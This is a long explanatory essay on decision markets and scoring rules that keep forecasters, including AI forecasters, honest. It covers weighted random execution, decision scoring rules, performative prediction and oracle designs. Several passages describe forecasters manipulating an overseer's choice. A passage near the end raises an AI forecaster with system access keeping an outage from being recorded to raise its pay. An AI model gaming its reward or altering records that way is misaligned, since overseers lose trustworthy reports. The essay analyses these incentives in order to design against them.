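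The derivation requires that, once the forecasts are final, only chance decides which action goes ahead. If the overseer also uses private information, the weights must reflect it. Suppose the senior engineer's review sorts sound patches from flawed ones perfectly, and the overseer then merges 90 percent of the sound patches and 30 percent of the flawed ones by lottery. Dividing every score by the overall merge rate of 60 percent leaves the fair outage forecast at 12 percent. Dividing by 0.9 for the sound patches and 0.3 for the flawed ones raises it to the correct 20 percent, because each merged flawed patch then counts three times as much as a merged sound one. This works only if the overseer holds an actual lottery, because an engineer who approves 90 percent of sound patches by judgment may be rejecting the other 10 percent for reasons related to outages.

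### Three schemes that use chance

Discussions of "adding some randomness" to a decision market often run together three different schemes.

An organiser can occasionally pick an action at random and pay out bets on it at the usual rate, without weighting. Traders do not distinguish a random choice from a deliberate one.

The organiser can also settle bets only when the decision is made at random. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the organiser decides however it likes, including by following the prices. On 20, the bets count and the organiser decides by flipping a coin. Samin, another participant in the debate over futarchy, proposes the same with a 0.1 percent chance of settlement. An older version by Hanson uses two dice. If both show a one, the organiser flips a coin to decide whether to change the policy, and it looks only at prices conditional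 on that event.

The remaining scheme settles and weights every bet on the executed action, as in the theorem. Dynomight describes a version for appeals from banned commenters that Scott Alexander might read. Alexander would read every appeal priced on the market at more than a 25 percent chance of success. For any other appeal, he would roll a ten-sided die, read the appeal only if he rolled a ten, and multiply the stakes by ten.

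| Scheme | Bets that settle | What a fair price estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice without weighting | All bets on the executed action, at the normal rate | The conditional forecast, slightly diluted |
| Settlement on random draws only | Bets on the executed action, if chance chose it | The causal forecast |
| Weighting every settlement | All bets on the executed action, divided by its probability | The causal forecast |

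If bets settle only when the action is drawn at random, the overseer can use private information or change its mind in the other cases without working out a probability for each action. But this discards most of the outcomes the overseer sees. With the 20-sided die and two actions, each action has a 2.5 percent chance of being drawn at random and having its bets settled. To give traders the same expected stakes as in an ordinary market, the organiser would have to multiply payments by 40 for both actions. If the overseer instead settles bets every time with weighted payments, and executes the favourite 97.5 percent of the time, the factor is still 40 for the other action but only 1.03 for the favourite.

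### A small dose of chance

Rasmont, whose bronze bull wins approval because traders associate it with good times, rejects randomisation as a remedy. His complaint about occasional random choice is that it hardly weakens the association. If the organiser decides a share ε of cases by coin flip, the chance of approval in good times moves from a to

(1 − ε) × a + ε/2

In the worked case, a was 80 percent, and the bull appeared to raise welfare by 0.25 but actually lowered it by 0.05. If the organiser decides 5 percent of cases by coin flip, a falls to 78.5 percent and the apparent benefit falls to 0.235. The organiser would have to decide more than five in six cases this way before the bull stopped looking beneficial.

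This objection is sound against randomising without weighting, whether or not Rasmont's assumption about the source of the association is correct. It doesn't apply to weighted settlement, which restores good and bad times to their true proportions even if random draws rarely overrule the market. It also doesn't apply to bets that settle only on random draws, because the draw is equally likely to approve the bull in good times and bad.

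It does apply to a less harmful scheme that Hanson proposes on Overcoming Bias. He points out that randomly dropping a change one was about to make does much less harm than randomly making a change one had rejected, so he suggests that a futarchy should randomly reject about 5 percent of the proposals it would otherwise accept. He argues that this should give good estimates of what happens without the change and leave a possible bias only in the estimates of what happens with it. A reader asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the rejection being random.

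In Rasmont's bull example, randomly rejecting 5 percent of the bulls that would have been approved barely changes the mix of rejected cases, most of which the market rejected in bad times. The fair price of the ordinary rejection contract rises only from 0.10 to 0.11, while average welfare without the bull is 0.25. A contract that settles only on random rejections is much more informative because it covers cases that were about to be approved. Since 80 percent of those cases occur in good times, the contract is worth 0.8 × 0.50, or 0.40. Subtracting this from the approval contract's value of 0.35 gives −0.05, which is exactly the effect of the bull.

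With that amendment, Hanson's proposal measures the effect of a change when the organisation was going to make it. It doesn't measure the effects of proposals that the market rejects, such as Rasmont's bailout. It also does little harm only if doing nothing is safe, and Rasmont observes that rejecting a stimulus in a slump is itself a drastic policy.

### Buying a decision when bets rarely count

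Settling bets only on random draws gives the right prices if traders care only about their bets. Every trader gets a refund when the decision is deliberate, so these traders have no reason to anticipate that decision. This answers Rasmont's objection that traders will anticipate the decision the prices lead to, which would turn the prices back into conditional forecasts as soon as anyone acts on them. His more serious objection concerns people who want a particular decision.

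In his example, a government uses such a market to choose between two contractors, Pork, Inc. and the more capable Honest Little Guy. Bets settle 1 percent of the time, when a coin flip picks the winner. Otherwise, officials choose the firm with the higher price 80 percent of the time. If Pork keeps its own price on top, it wins the contract through the officials with probability 0.99 × 0.8, or 79.2 percent. It loses its bets only if the coin picks it, which has a probability of 0.5 percent. With a contract worth B and potential betting losses of L, Pork's expected gain is

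0.792 × B − 0.005 × L

This stays positive until L reaches about 160 times B. For a contract worth $1 million, Pork could afford to risk about $158 million. An honest trader who notices that Pork's price is 10 cents too high can expect to make only a twentieth of a cent per contract by correcting it, which is less than the money would earn in government bonds.

Samin proposes making the market deeper to compensate for the shortage of honest traders. An organiser willing to spend $10,000 on attracting traders to an ordinary market could offer $10 million in one that settles 0.1 percent of the time, at the same expected cost. Samin guesses that an insurer covering many such markets would take on the risk for about $10,010. Everyone could then make bets 1,000 times as large. Greater depth also weakens Rasmont's figure, because in a market 100 times as deep, Pork would need 100 times as much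 money to move the price by a given amount. That cancels the advantage of rarely facing a loss.

Bets that end in refunds still tie up traders' money until then. Commenters on the two proposals suggested ways round this. An organiser could run 1,000 markets at once and announce that all but one, chosen at random, will end in refunds. A trader with $1,000 could then stake the full amount in every market, since only one of the bets can count. Dynomight has a similar plan for medical and social research, in which funders open markets on 100 expensive trials, run a random 5 percent of them to settle the bets, and use the other forecasts to choose further trials. Another commenter proposed letting traders buy claims that pay $1 only if the bets settle. In Pork's market, where a given contract has a 0.5 percent chance of counting, such a claim should cost about half a cent, and the trader could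 post it as collateral in place of the dollar.

These devices would lower the cost of capital but not the risk. Many traders would want more than 1,000 times the profit to accept a one in a thousand chance of getting it. The numbers in the exchange are all invented, so it shows what market depth would have to achieve, but not whether real traders would supply that depth.

When every settlement is weighted, a manipulator expects to lose as much on a rarely executed action as on a common one, because the larger stakes exactly offset the smaller chance of settlement. Under the Brier score, a trader who moves a price x away from the truth expects to lose x². A trader who stands to gain more than this from the decision will still misreport. To prevent this, the overseer can only raise the stakes for everyone or subtract the outside benefit from the trader's payoff, as Boutilier proposed for the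 mayor's weather forecaster.

### Bad actions, large payments and broken promises

Randomising means sometimes doing what the forecasts advise against. Suppose the overseer has the three patches with outage risks of 12, 9 and 20 percent, plus the fourth with a risk of 95 percent, and gives each of the three worse ones a 1 percent chance. The overall risk rises from 9 to 10 percent:

0.97 × 9 + 0.01 × (12 + 20 + 95) = 10.0

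The fourth patch accounts for most of the increase. Cutting its chance of being executed to 0.01 percent would make the increase small, but the overseer would then have to multiply scores for that patch by 10,000.

Chen and colleagues show that this trade-off is unavoidable. If an action's chance of execution can come arbitrarily close to zero, there is no limit to what the organiser of a strictly proper market might have to pay. An organiser with a fixed budget can find the lowest chance they can afford to give each action by dividing the largest unweighted payment they could owe for it, given the opening and closing forecasts, by the budget. In the example with B's price, suppose each point of Brier score is worth $1,000. Moving B from 0.3 to 0.5 could cost the organiser $240 before weighting, so with a budget of $12,000, B needs a chance of at least 2 percent. The organiser can give all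 the remaining probability to the favourite. If the minimum chances add up to more than 100 percent, the budget is too small for any decision rule.

Forecasters also risk large losses. The honest trader who corrected B's price expected to gain 0.04, but the standard deviation of the payment was 0.91, more than twenty times as much. The theorem assumes that traders are indifferent to this risk. An AI forecaster trained on its scores doesn't risk money, but rare, large scores make its training signal noisy, so it may need many decisions before it learns anything about the actions the overseer seldom takes.

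Forecasters must also believe that the overseer will carry out a randomly chosen action even if it looks bad. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a project manager choosing between two developers cannot credibly promise to risk hiring the slower one. The chair of Tesla's board, who consults markets about firing Elon Musk in Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, would have to be willing to fire him on the roll of a die.

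Traders who doubt that the overseer will honour the random draw again have an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose they think the overseer always honours a draw for the favourite but only sometimes honours a draw for the other action. Correcting B's price to 0.50 then earns 0.04 multiplied by the share of those draws honoured, while pushing it to 0.61 still earns 0.0279. Exaggerating therefore earns more once traders expect the overseer to honour fewer than about 70 percent of draws for the other action. A public lottery, with software that carries out the result automatically, would make the overseer's promise easier to believe.

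Some actions are too dangerous to execute at random. Dynomight recommends randomisation but hopes that NATO will not use it to decide on a no-fly zone. An overseer should not give even a one in a thousand chance to a patch that might delete customers' payment records. If the overseer removes such actions from the lottery, the theorem covers only the remaining actions, and no scoring rule can guarantee honest forecasts about the removed ones. The overseer has to screen them out without relying on a forecaster who gains from the result.

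Randomisation is also limited to decisions that the overseer controls. Someone worried about a lawsuit from Apple cannot make Apple sue at random. The overseer can randomise whether someone attempts something difficult, but not whether they succeed, so a market can estimate the effect of trying to write a popular novel but not of having written one.

Sometimes chance decides an outcome without deliberate randomization. Dynomight reports that Hanson suggested bets on the consequences of an election that count only if the vote is very close, so that the winner is more or less a matter of luck. The forecasts then apply only to narrow victories, which may have consequences of their own. For example, if one candidate would contest a narrow defeat, the resulting unrest would count against the winner.

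### Contracts for traders, and simulated markets

Professional traders are used to buying contracts, not to reporting probabilities for every action and collecting a weighted score. Weighting makes such contracts awkward because a trader cannot know at the time of purchase what the contract will cost or pay. If a trader buys a contract on B at 30 cents, the weighted contract costs 32 cents and pays $1.05 on success if B ends with a 95 percent chance of execution, but costs $6 and pays $20 if B ends with a 5 percent chance. Chen and colleagues noted that their scores would require contracts with variable payouts or large upfront costs, and left a more natural design to later work. Wenlong Wang and Thomas Pfeiffer have since proposed a market in securities that gives traders the same expected payoffs as the weighted scores, although the actual payoffs can be distributed differently.

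Wang and Pfeiffer also tested weighted scores in simulations of a contextual bandit problem, in which a decision maker repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs depend on the circumstances. Several software agents each saw part of the relevant information and learned to forecast from their scores. With random choice and weighted scores, they learned about as efficiently as a single agent that saw everything. When the system always took the option that looked best, the agents learned to manipulate it, as the theory predicts. The simulations confirm that learning systems can find both honest and dishonest strategies on their own. They do not show how human traders would respond to rare, large payments, or how often an organiser would keep its word.

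### Forecasting something observable for every action

An overseer unwilling to randomise can ask about an outcome that it will observe whatever it decides. It could, for example, replay a week of recorded traffic through all three patches in a test environment and score the forecaster's predictions of how many payments each patch fails to process. Every forecast can then be checked against a result, so an ordinary Brier score is enough and the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the decision.

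The drawback is that the overseer cares about outages, not the replay. A patch could pass the replay and still fail under next month's traffic, and an agent rewarded on the forecasts would learn to write such patches. The overseer can check how well replay results predict outages, but only for patches it has merged. If it merges only patches that an engineer has reviewed, the check has the same selection effect as the forecasts it was meant to replace. A proxy is most useful when it captures nearly everything that matters about an action, or when the overseer executes a few actions at random to find out what the proxy misses.

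In January 2026, Scott Alexander proposed using the price of a conditional market just before a decision as a proxy, which can be applied to almost any decision. In *Mantic Monday*, he imagines one market on how much the economy will grow if the Democrats win the next presidential election, and another on how much it will grow if the Republicans win. In his example, there is a 25 percent chance that someone strikes oil before the election, which would help both the economy and the Republicans.

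| | Oil | No oil |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 75% |
| Chance that the Republicans win | 90% | 50% |
| Growth if the Republicans win | 7% | 2% |
| Growth if the Democrats win | 10% | 5% |

Growth is three points higher under the Democrats in either case. But a Republican victory is a sign of oil, so the ordinary conditional markets are worth 3.9 percent for the Republicans and 5.3 percent for the Democrats, a gap of only 1.4 points.

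Alexander would add a second pair of markets, on what the prices in the original pair will be on the day before the election. By then everyone knows whether there is oil, and the prices should be 7 and 10 percent if there is and 2 and 5 percent if there isn't. The forecasts of those prices are therefore

- Republicans: 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.25
- Democrats: 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.25

The gap is three points, which is correct. Both prices will exist on the eve of the election whoever wins, so the organiser never has to cancel a bet in the second pair. The calculation is the same as the adjustment for Kim Jong-un's survival in the Korean example, but it doesn't require listing common causes or opening a market for each combination of them.

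Alexander concedes that the correction does not account for causes that bettors still don't know about on the eve of the vote. For example, voters may each feel slightly better off and vote Republican for that reason before any statistics show that the economy is strong. The correction would also not account for spiteful billionaires and private reviews, because they remain hidden until the decision.

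His scheme also relies on accurate final prices for every option. That is reasonable in an election that either side could win, because traders on both sides have money at stake, but less so when the prices determine the decision. In the two-coin market, once traders know that B is the tails coin, they profit from selling it only until its price falls below coin A's 60 cents. After that they expect their trades to be refunded, so the price may stop at 55 cents instead of falling to zero. If B's chance of heads is 59 percent, an accurate forecast of its closing price would be 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.55, or about 82 cents. An overseer who always follows the forecasts would therefore still need to execute some actions at random to keep the final prices accurate.

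### Answers that nobody reads

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, even if it has no influence on which action goes ahead. This is called performative prediction. If a forecaster says a merged patch has a 40 percent risk of causing an outage, engineers may watch the service more closely and prevent the outage, which makes the forecast look wrong. A forecaster trained to be accurate might learn to prefer self-fulfilling predictions.

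Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a remedy for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. After the oracle produces its answer, a random draw determines whether anyone will see it. Usually people read and use the answer, and the oracle receives a fixed reward. Occasionally nobody sees the answer, and the reward depends on how well it matches the outcome. The answer can affect the reward only when nobody reads it, so the oracle has no incentive to choose an answer for its effect on readers. Its best answer is a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it.

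This is similar to settling bets only on random draws, but the chance event hides the forecast and does not by itself choose the action. If the overseer decides as usual when the forecast is hidden, a forecast for the riskiest patch still describes the cases where the overseer would have merged it unaided, perhaps after a private review. To get a causal forecast, the overseer must also choose the action at random whenever the forecast is hidden. If forecasts are hidden 3 percent of the time and the overseer then picks among three patches with equal probability, each patch has a 1 percent chance of providing a score. In those cases the overseer loses the oracle's advice, and the random choices may do harm.

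The hidden cases also have to resemble the rest. A forecast of what happens when nobody reads the warning may be too pessimistic for an overseer who reads it and takes precautions, so the overseer still has to judge how much the precautions will help. And the answer has to stay hidden until the outcome is known. If an engineer can look it up in a log before then, the oracle can again gain from influencing what that engineer does.

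## Paying for a recommendation and its outcome

An overseer who is unwilling to execute bad patches at random can ask the forecaster to name one action and predict only its result, instead of forecasting every action. The overseer carries out that action and pays the forecaster based on the prediction and the actual result. This tests every forecast the overseer asks for, but the overseer still needs a payment rule that leads the forecaster to name the best action as well as predict its result honestly.

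### A payment built from a curve

Suppose the overseer gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good it is. Let y be the utility of the outcome that occurs and m the forecaster's prediction of its average. The overseer chooses a function G that is increasing and convex, so that its graph rises and curves upwards, and pays

G(m) + G′(m) × (y − m)

where G′(m) is the slope of the graph at m. As y varies, this formula traces the straight line that touches the graph at m. If the true average utility of the recommended action is μ, the forecaster's expected payment is the height of that line at μ:

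G(m) + G′(m) × (μ − m)

A tangent to an upward-curving graph never rises above it, so this is at most G(μ). It equals G(μ) when m = μ, so a forecaster who is honest about the chosen action earns G(μ). Since G is increasing, the forecaster earns most by recommending the action with the highest μ.

With G(m) = m², the payment is 2my − m². If y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, that equals y − (y − m)², which is the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 for success, the rule that stopped a single forecaster from steering the overseer towards predictable failures. For an action A that succeeds with probability 0.6 and an action B that succeeds with probability 0.1, the forecaster can expect:

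| Recommendation | Forecast of success | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| A | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.60 | −0.24 |

B is still easier to predict, but the bonus averages 0.6 for A and only 0.1 for B, which more than offsets B's advantage.

The overseer has to choose the utility scale carefully, because m² increases with m only when m is positive. If it records an outage as −1 and no outage as 0, a patch with a 9 percent outage risk has an average utility of −0.09. The forecaster earns 0.008 for recommending that patch and 0.90 for recommending one with a 95 percent risk, so it would recommend the worst patch available. Recording an outage as 0 and no outage as 1 fixes this, because the forecaster then earns 0.83 for the safer patch and 0.0025 for the riskier one.

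### Selling the forecaster shares

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe such payments as a sale of shares in the overseer's project. Each share pays its owner the realised utility y, and the price rises as the forecaster buys more. Under the m² rule, a forecaster who holds q shares can buy slightly more at a price of q/2 per share. A forecaster who thinks a share is worth 0.60 keeps buying until the price reaches 0.60, at 1.2 shares. These cost 0.36 in total and pay 0.72 on average by the forecaster's estimate, for an expected profit of 0.36.

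The price at which the forecaster stops buying is its forecast. Owning shares also gives it a reason to recommend the best action, because the price list is the same whichever action it recommends. A forecaster that recommends B and values it honestly buys only 0.2 shares and makes 0.01.

Under the simplest contract in this family, the overseer gives the forecaster a fixed number of shares and sells no more. This rewards a good recommendation but not an accurate forecast. The overseer can reward both by giving away one share and selling others at rising prices, which corresponds to G(m) = m + m². The free share helps when all the options are poor. Recommending an action with a 20 percent chance of success instead of a 10 percent one earns the forecaster an extra 0.03 under m² alone, and an extra 0.13 with the free share.

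Once the forecast is fixed, the payment has to be linear in the realised utility. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn against paying an expert in proportion to the exponential of the utility. Suppose a safe action always yields a utility of 1.1, and a risky one yields 0 or 2 with equal probability. The risky action has the lower average utility, but if the payment equals the exponential of the utility, the expert expects 4.19 from the risky action and 3.00 from the safe one. The convex G does not create this incentive to take risks, because it applies to the forecast average and not to the outcome.

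### What the theorem rules out

According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, every payment that makes honesty optimal has this form, apart from some degenerate cases. The function's slope must never be negative. The function may have corners, where any line that touches the graph from below can be used. A constant payment qualifies, since it gives no reason to lie. If the slope is positive, only a best action maximises the forecaster's expected payment.

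The function has to be convex because it is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, and such an edge always curves upwards. For any fixed report, the expected payment is a straight line in the true average μ, and an honest forecaster must get the highest of these lines at every μ. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) applies the same reasoning to a much wider class of problems, including auctions, where bidders rather than forecasters have private information to reveal.

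The theorem also implies that, beyond the recommendation, payments of this kind can make the forecaster strictly prefer honesty only about the action's expected utility. Suppose the utility is 1 if there is no outage, 0.5 if there is a minor one and 0 if there is a serious one. A steady patch always causes a minor outage, while a gamble causes no outage half the time and a serious one otherwise. Both have an expected utility of 0.5, so these payments can't make the forecaster strictly prefer to report honestly which of the two sets of outcomes it expects.

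An honest forecaster must expect the same payment for recommending the steady patch as for recommending the gamble. If the steady patch earned more, the forecaster would still recommend it over a patch very slightly better than the gamble. We can call the common payment V. A third possible report gives a 25 percent chance of no outage, 50 percent of a minor one and 25 percent of a serious one. Whether the patch is really the steady one or the gamble, this report can't earn more than V, because otherwise the forecaster would gain by lying. The report is an even blend of the two patches, so when it is true, its expected payment is the average of what it earns in those two cases. That average must also be V, so the report earns exactly V in both. A forecaster who knows that the patch is steady can therefore describe it as the blend without losing anything.

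An overseer who especially wants to avoid serious outages can reflect this in the utilities, for example by raising the utility of a minor outage to 0.8. The steady patch then averages 0.8 and the gamble 0.5, so the forecaster prefers the steady patch. The overseer still learns only the average, so it shouldn't rely on the forecaster to mention serious outages.

### Recommendations that depend on a private review

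If the overseer always follows the recommendation, the forecaster learns nothing new from its choice, and the forecast for the recommended action is causal. This is more complicated when the overseer has evidence that the forecaster hasn't seen, such as a senior engineer's private review. Oesterheld and Conitzer allow for such evidence by asking the forecaster to predict what the overseer will find and to give a separate recommendation for each possible finding.

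In the earlier mix of patches, half have a 4 percent outage risk and half have a 36 percent risk. Suppose the review always passes the safer patches and fails the riskier ones, and keeping the existing code carries a 10 percent risk. The forecaster gives the patch a 50 percent chance of passing. It recommends merging if the patch passes, with a forecast average utility of 0.96, and keeping the old code if it fails, with a forecast of 0.90. After the review, the overseer follows the recommendation for that result and applies the m² rule to the corresponding forecast. The overseer can also pay an ordinary Brier score for the forecast of the review, because the forecaster cannot influence whether the patch passes.

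The selection effect remains, but it is now explicit. The 0.96 applies to patches that pass the review, whereas an unreviewed patch would average 0.80. To keep this distinction clear, the overseer must reveal the review's result when it pays. If the engineer can also veto a recommended merge on a hunch, and the overseer cancels the payment after a veto, the forecast again describes only the patches that are not vetoed.

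The overseer can use the same method to get a backup plan. If the best patch might conflict with another change, the overseer can ask the forecaster what to merge then. The forecaster has a reason to answer honestly as long as the conflict has some chance of occurring.

### When the forecaster can reveal more than an average

Chen and colleagues, whose theorem on random execution requires every action to have some chance, also studied recommendations. They asked which preferences an overseer can have if a single expert is to reveal the overseer's favourite action. Their overseer compares whole distributions of outcomes and need not care only about average utility. They proved that a suitable payment exists if and only if some convex function of the distribution ranks every preferred distribution above the less preferred one. (The function must also have a touching line at every point.)

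An overseer who maximises expected utility passes the test, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities and linear functions are convex. An overseer fails if they like two patches equally but strictly prefer a coin toss between them to either one. An expert's expected payment from the coin toss can't exceed the better of its payments for the two patches, so the expert never gains by recommending the toss.

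If the function is strictly convex, the expert also has a strict incentive to reveal the full distribution of outcomes. This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's result, though the two seem to conflict. When the only outcomes are success and failure, the probability of success determines the whole distribution, and its square is a strictly convex function that ranks actions correctly. With three or more grades of outcome, an overseer who cares only about average utility must give the same value to the steady patch, the gamble, and every mixture of the two, which a strictly convex function cannot do. The expert then has a strict incentive to reveal the full distribution only if the overseer's preferences have some extra curvature, such as a liking for predictable results.

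Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, deliberately add a little of that curvature. They pay the forecaster the realised utility plus Δ times a strictly proper score, with both utility and score on a scale from 0 to 1. If the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than Δ, the score can never make a worse action pay more, but it still rewards an accurate forecast for the action taken. They call this rule observationally strictly proper because every optimal report is accurate about the actions that can occur, though not necessarily about rejected actions.

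Suppose the steady patch still averages 0.50, and an improved gamble averages 0.52 by causing no outage 52 percent of the time. With a rescaled quadratic score, an honest forecaster expects:

| | Steady patch | Improved gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| Average accuracy score | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| Total payment, Δ = 0.10 | 0.600 | 0.595 |
| Total payment, Δ = 0.01 | 0.510 | 0.528 |

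When Δ is 0.10, the forecaster recommends the worse patch because its outcome is more predictable, but when Δ is 0.01, it recommends the better one. This does not contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer either, because they require the payment to work for every possible belief, while Boeken and his colleagues exclude beliefs under which two actions are nearly tied.

In practice the overseer rarely knows how far apart its options are. Boeken and his colleagues suggest using the method for decisions about a high-risk, high-reward action, such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. Elsewhere the harm is limited, because a forecaster will never give up more than Δ of expected utility for a better accuracy score. The more serious weakness is that a Δ small enough to be safe gives the forecaster little incentive to be accurate. With Δ at 0.01, a forecaster who describes the steady patch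 as the 25–50–25 blend loses less than 0.002.

### Forecasts that change the result

Boeken and his colleagues also examine what happens when the forecast affects the outcome. In their simplified example, officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 50 percent. There are always few cases with distancing and many without it. No single forecast can be right, because a forecast above 50 percent leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many. A pair of conditional forecasts can be right if one predicts few cases with distancing and the other predicts many without it.

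Conditioning on the action works because the forecast affects the cases only by influencing the decision. If an alarming forecast also leads engineers to watch the payment service more closely, conditioning on the merge alone isn't enough. The overseer would have to treat "merge with extra monitoring" and "merge with ordinary monitoring" as different actions, so that the forecaster can predict the result of each.

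Boeken and his colleagues prove that if forecasts can influence the decision at all, ordinary scores can reward a false conditional forecast, even for the action that goes ahead. For example, an overseer might think any forecast above 95 percent is too good to be true, and have to choose between a patch that is certain to work and another that works half the time. If the forecaster honestly says 100 percent for the first, the overseer merges the second, and the forecaster expects a Brier loss of 0.25. If it says 90 percent for the first, the overseer merges that patch and the loss is 0.01. The lie leads the overseer to merge the better patch but gives it a wrong forecast for that patch. Giving every action some chance of execution doesn't solve this unless the overseer also weights the scores. The recommendation rule avoids the problem because the overseer promises to do what the forecaster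 recommends.

If the overseer sees several independent results under the same forecast, it has another option. The expected Brier loss is p(1 − p) + (p − r)², and the first term is what makes predictable actions attractive. With repeated results, the overseer can estimate that term and remove it. If an action goes ahead n times and succeeds in a share p̂ of them, the corrected loss is

(p̂ − r)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

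which averages (p − r)². An honest forecaster then expects a loss of zero on every action, however hard it is to predict, and has no reason to steer. It also has no reason to care which action the overseer takes, but the overseer can supply one by adding a share of the realised utility. Best of all, this doesn't require a known gap between the actions. It does require at least two runs of each action that goes ahead, which suits an overseer who installs the same patch on many separate servers better than one who is deciding whether to replace a chief executive.

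### More than one adviser

Chen and colleagues left open the case where several experts give recommendations. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the form for a single expert largely carries over to this case. If an expert's information could overturn any conclusion the others have reached, that expert's payment must be a decision scoring rule. In particular, no expert may profit when the project fails, which rules out short-selling (betting that a share will lose value).

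This explains why the success bonus doesn't work in a decision market. A trader who moves a forecast from m₀ to m₁ receives the new score minus the old one, which under the m² rule is equivalent to holding 2(m₁ − m₀) shares in the action. Lowering A from 0.60 to 0.49 gives the trader −0.22 shares in A, so they gain if A fails. Raising B from 0.30 to 0.61 gives the trader 0.62 shares in B and none in A, so they want B to go ahead even when A is better.

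Under the ban on short-selling, an expert who changes the decision can expect to earn no more than one who confirms it. Suppose one expert discovers that the favourite patch is dangerous and that another patch has a 90 percent chance of success, while a second expert merely confirms that the favourite has a 90 percent chance. If nothing the others know could change either conclusion, both experts must expect the same payment. A prediction market would pay the first far more. Oesterheld and Conitzer see only one way to favour useful experts, which is to set their pay in advance according to how much their information is likely to be worth.

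Their theorem makes an exception for an expert who cannot change the decision, whom an overseer can safely reward with an ordinary Brier score. The overseer could therefore pay one forecaster in shares for a recommendation, commit to it, and then ask a second forecaster for the full distribution of outcomes. The second forecaster would have no reason to favour predictable patches. But if the overseer would cancel the merge after a forecast of disaster, the second forecaster could influence the decision and would again have an incentive to mislead.

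### What the overseer gives up

The overseer must give the outcome a numerical score. It can read the forecasts, choose an action, and then score only what happens, so it doesn't need to write down a utility for every possible outcome in advance. But it must score the outcome by the same standard it uses to choose. If it cares about losing customer data but rewards only the absence of outages, the forecaster will recommend patches that keep the service running, whether or not they lose data.

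This method also requires waiting for the outcome, which takes six months for the payment service, and it still gives no reliable information about the rejected patches. An overseer who wants to train an agent on three patches therefore gets only one usable number.

Research costs money too, and a human expert with a small share may not do enough of it. Suppose a load test would cost the expert $30,000 and raise the overseer's expected profit by $100,000. An expert with a 20 percent share would skip the test, because it would bring them only $20,000, while one with a 50 percent share would run it. For an overseer who knows nothing about the expert's costs, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the contract with the smallest worst-case regret gives each of n experts a share of 1/(n + 1). Regret here means the shortfall from what an overseer who knew and controlled everything would earn. With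 one expert the share is half, and the regret in this example could still approach $50,000 if the test were almost free, because the overseer would overpay, or if it cost slightly more than $50,000, because the expert wouldn't run it.

A payment that also rewards accuracy can lead the expert to prefer research that doesn't help the decision. Suppose two patches each have a 50 percent chance of success. Studying the second patch would show whether its chance is really 45 or 55 percent. Studying next quarter's traffic would show whether the chance for both patches is 20 or 80 percent. Only the patch study can improve the decision, raising the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points on average. But under the m² rule it adds about 0.026 to the expert's expected payment, while the traffic study adds 0.09. Oesterheld and Conitzer report that fixed shares are the only contracts that reveal the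 best action without ever making irrelevant research more attractive in this way. The overseer therefore has to choose between getting a forecast it can plan around and having an expert who investigates only what matters to the decision.

Finally, the forecaster has a stake in the measured result. After forecasting a 91 percent chance of no outage, it holds 1.82 shares, so it earns 1.82 more if the company records no outage than if it records one. Under the plain Brier score, the difference would be 0.82. This stake is harmless, or even useful, if the forecaster can affect the result only through good advice. But an AI forecaster with access to the company's systems might also be able to keep an outage from being recorded, which would earn it as much as preventing the outage. The overseer therefore needs a record of outages that the forecaster cannot alter.

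## Scoring forecasters against each other

To pay for a recommendation, the overseer must assign a numerical value to the result. An overseer who can't do that can ask two forecasters about every action and pay each for being more accurate than the other. Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto developed this method for forecasts that influence what they predict. In the simplest case, a single forecast changes its own outcome without any choice of action in between.

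### When a forecast changes its outcome

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

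The forecast is accurate only if f(p) equals p, which happens at 10, 60 and 90 percent. These values are the fixed points of f. Suppose the newspaper scores its system by Brier loss:

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

The system gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain. The announcement makes the run nearly certain, so it is only slightly false, and it leaves less uncertainty about the outcome than an honest forecast of 10 percent would. When a forecast can change the probability of an outcome, a proper scoring rule rewards moving that probability towards 0 or 1 as well as reporting it accurately.

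The main result of Oesterheld and colleagues limits how inaccurate the best-paid forecast can be. Let G be the curve of expected scores for honest forecasts. Then

error ≤ (response of the outcome to the forecast) × (slope of G) / (curvature of G)

with each quantity measured at the forecast itself. For the Brier score and two outcomes, this becomes

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − 0.5|

where L is the largest change in the real probability, in points, per point of change in the forecast. If L is 0.2, the forecast can be off by up to 10 points. For example, suppose that the only accurate forecast is 30 percent, and that each extra point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the real chance. The best-paid forecast is then about 23 percent, and the real chance about 29 percent.

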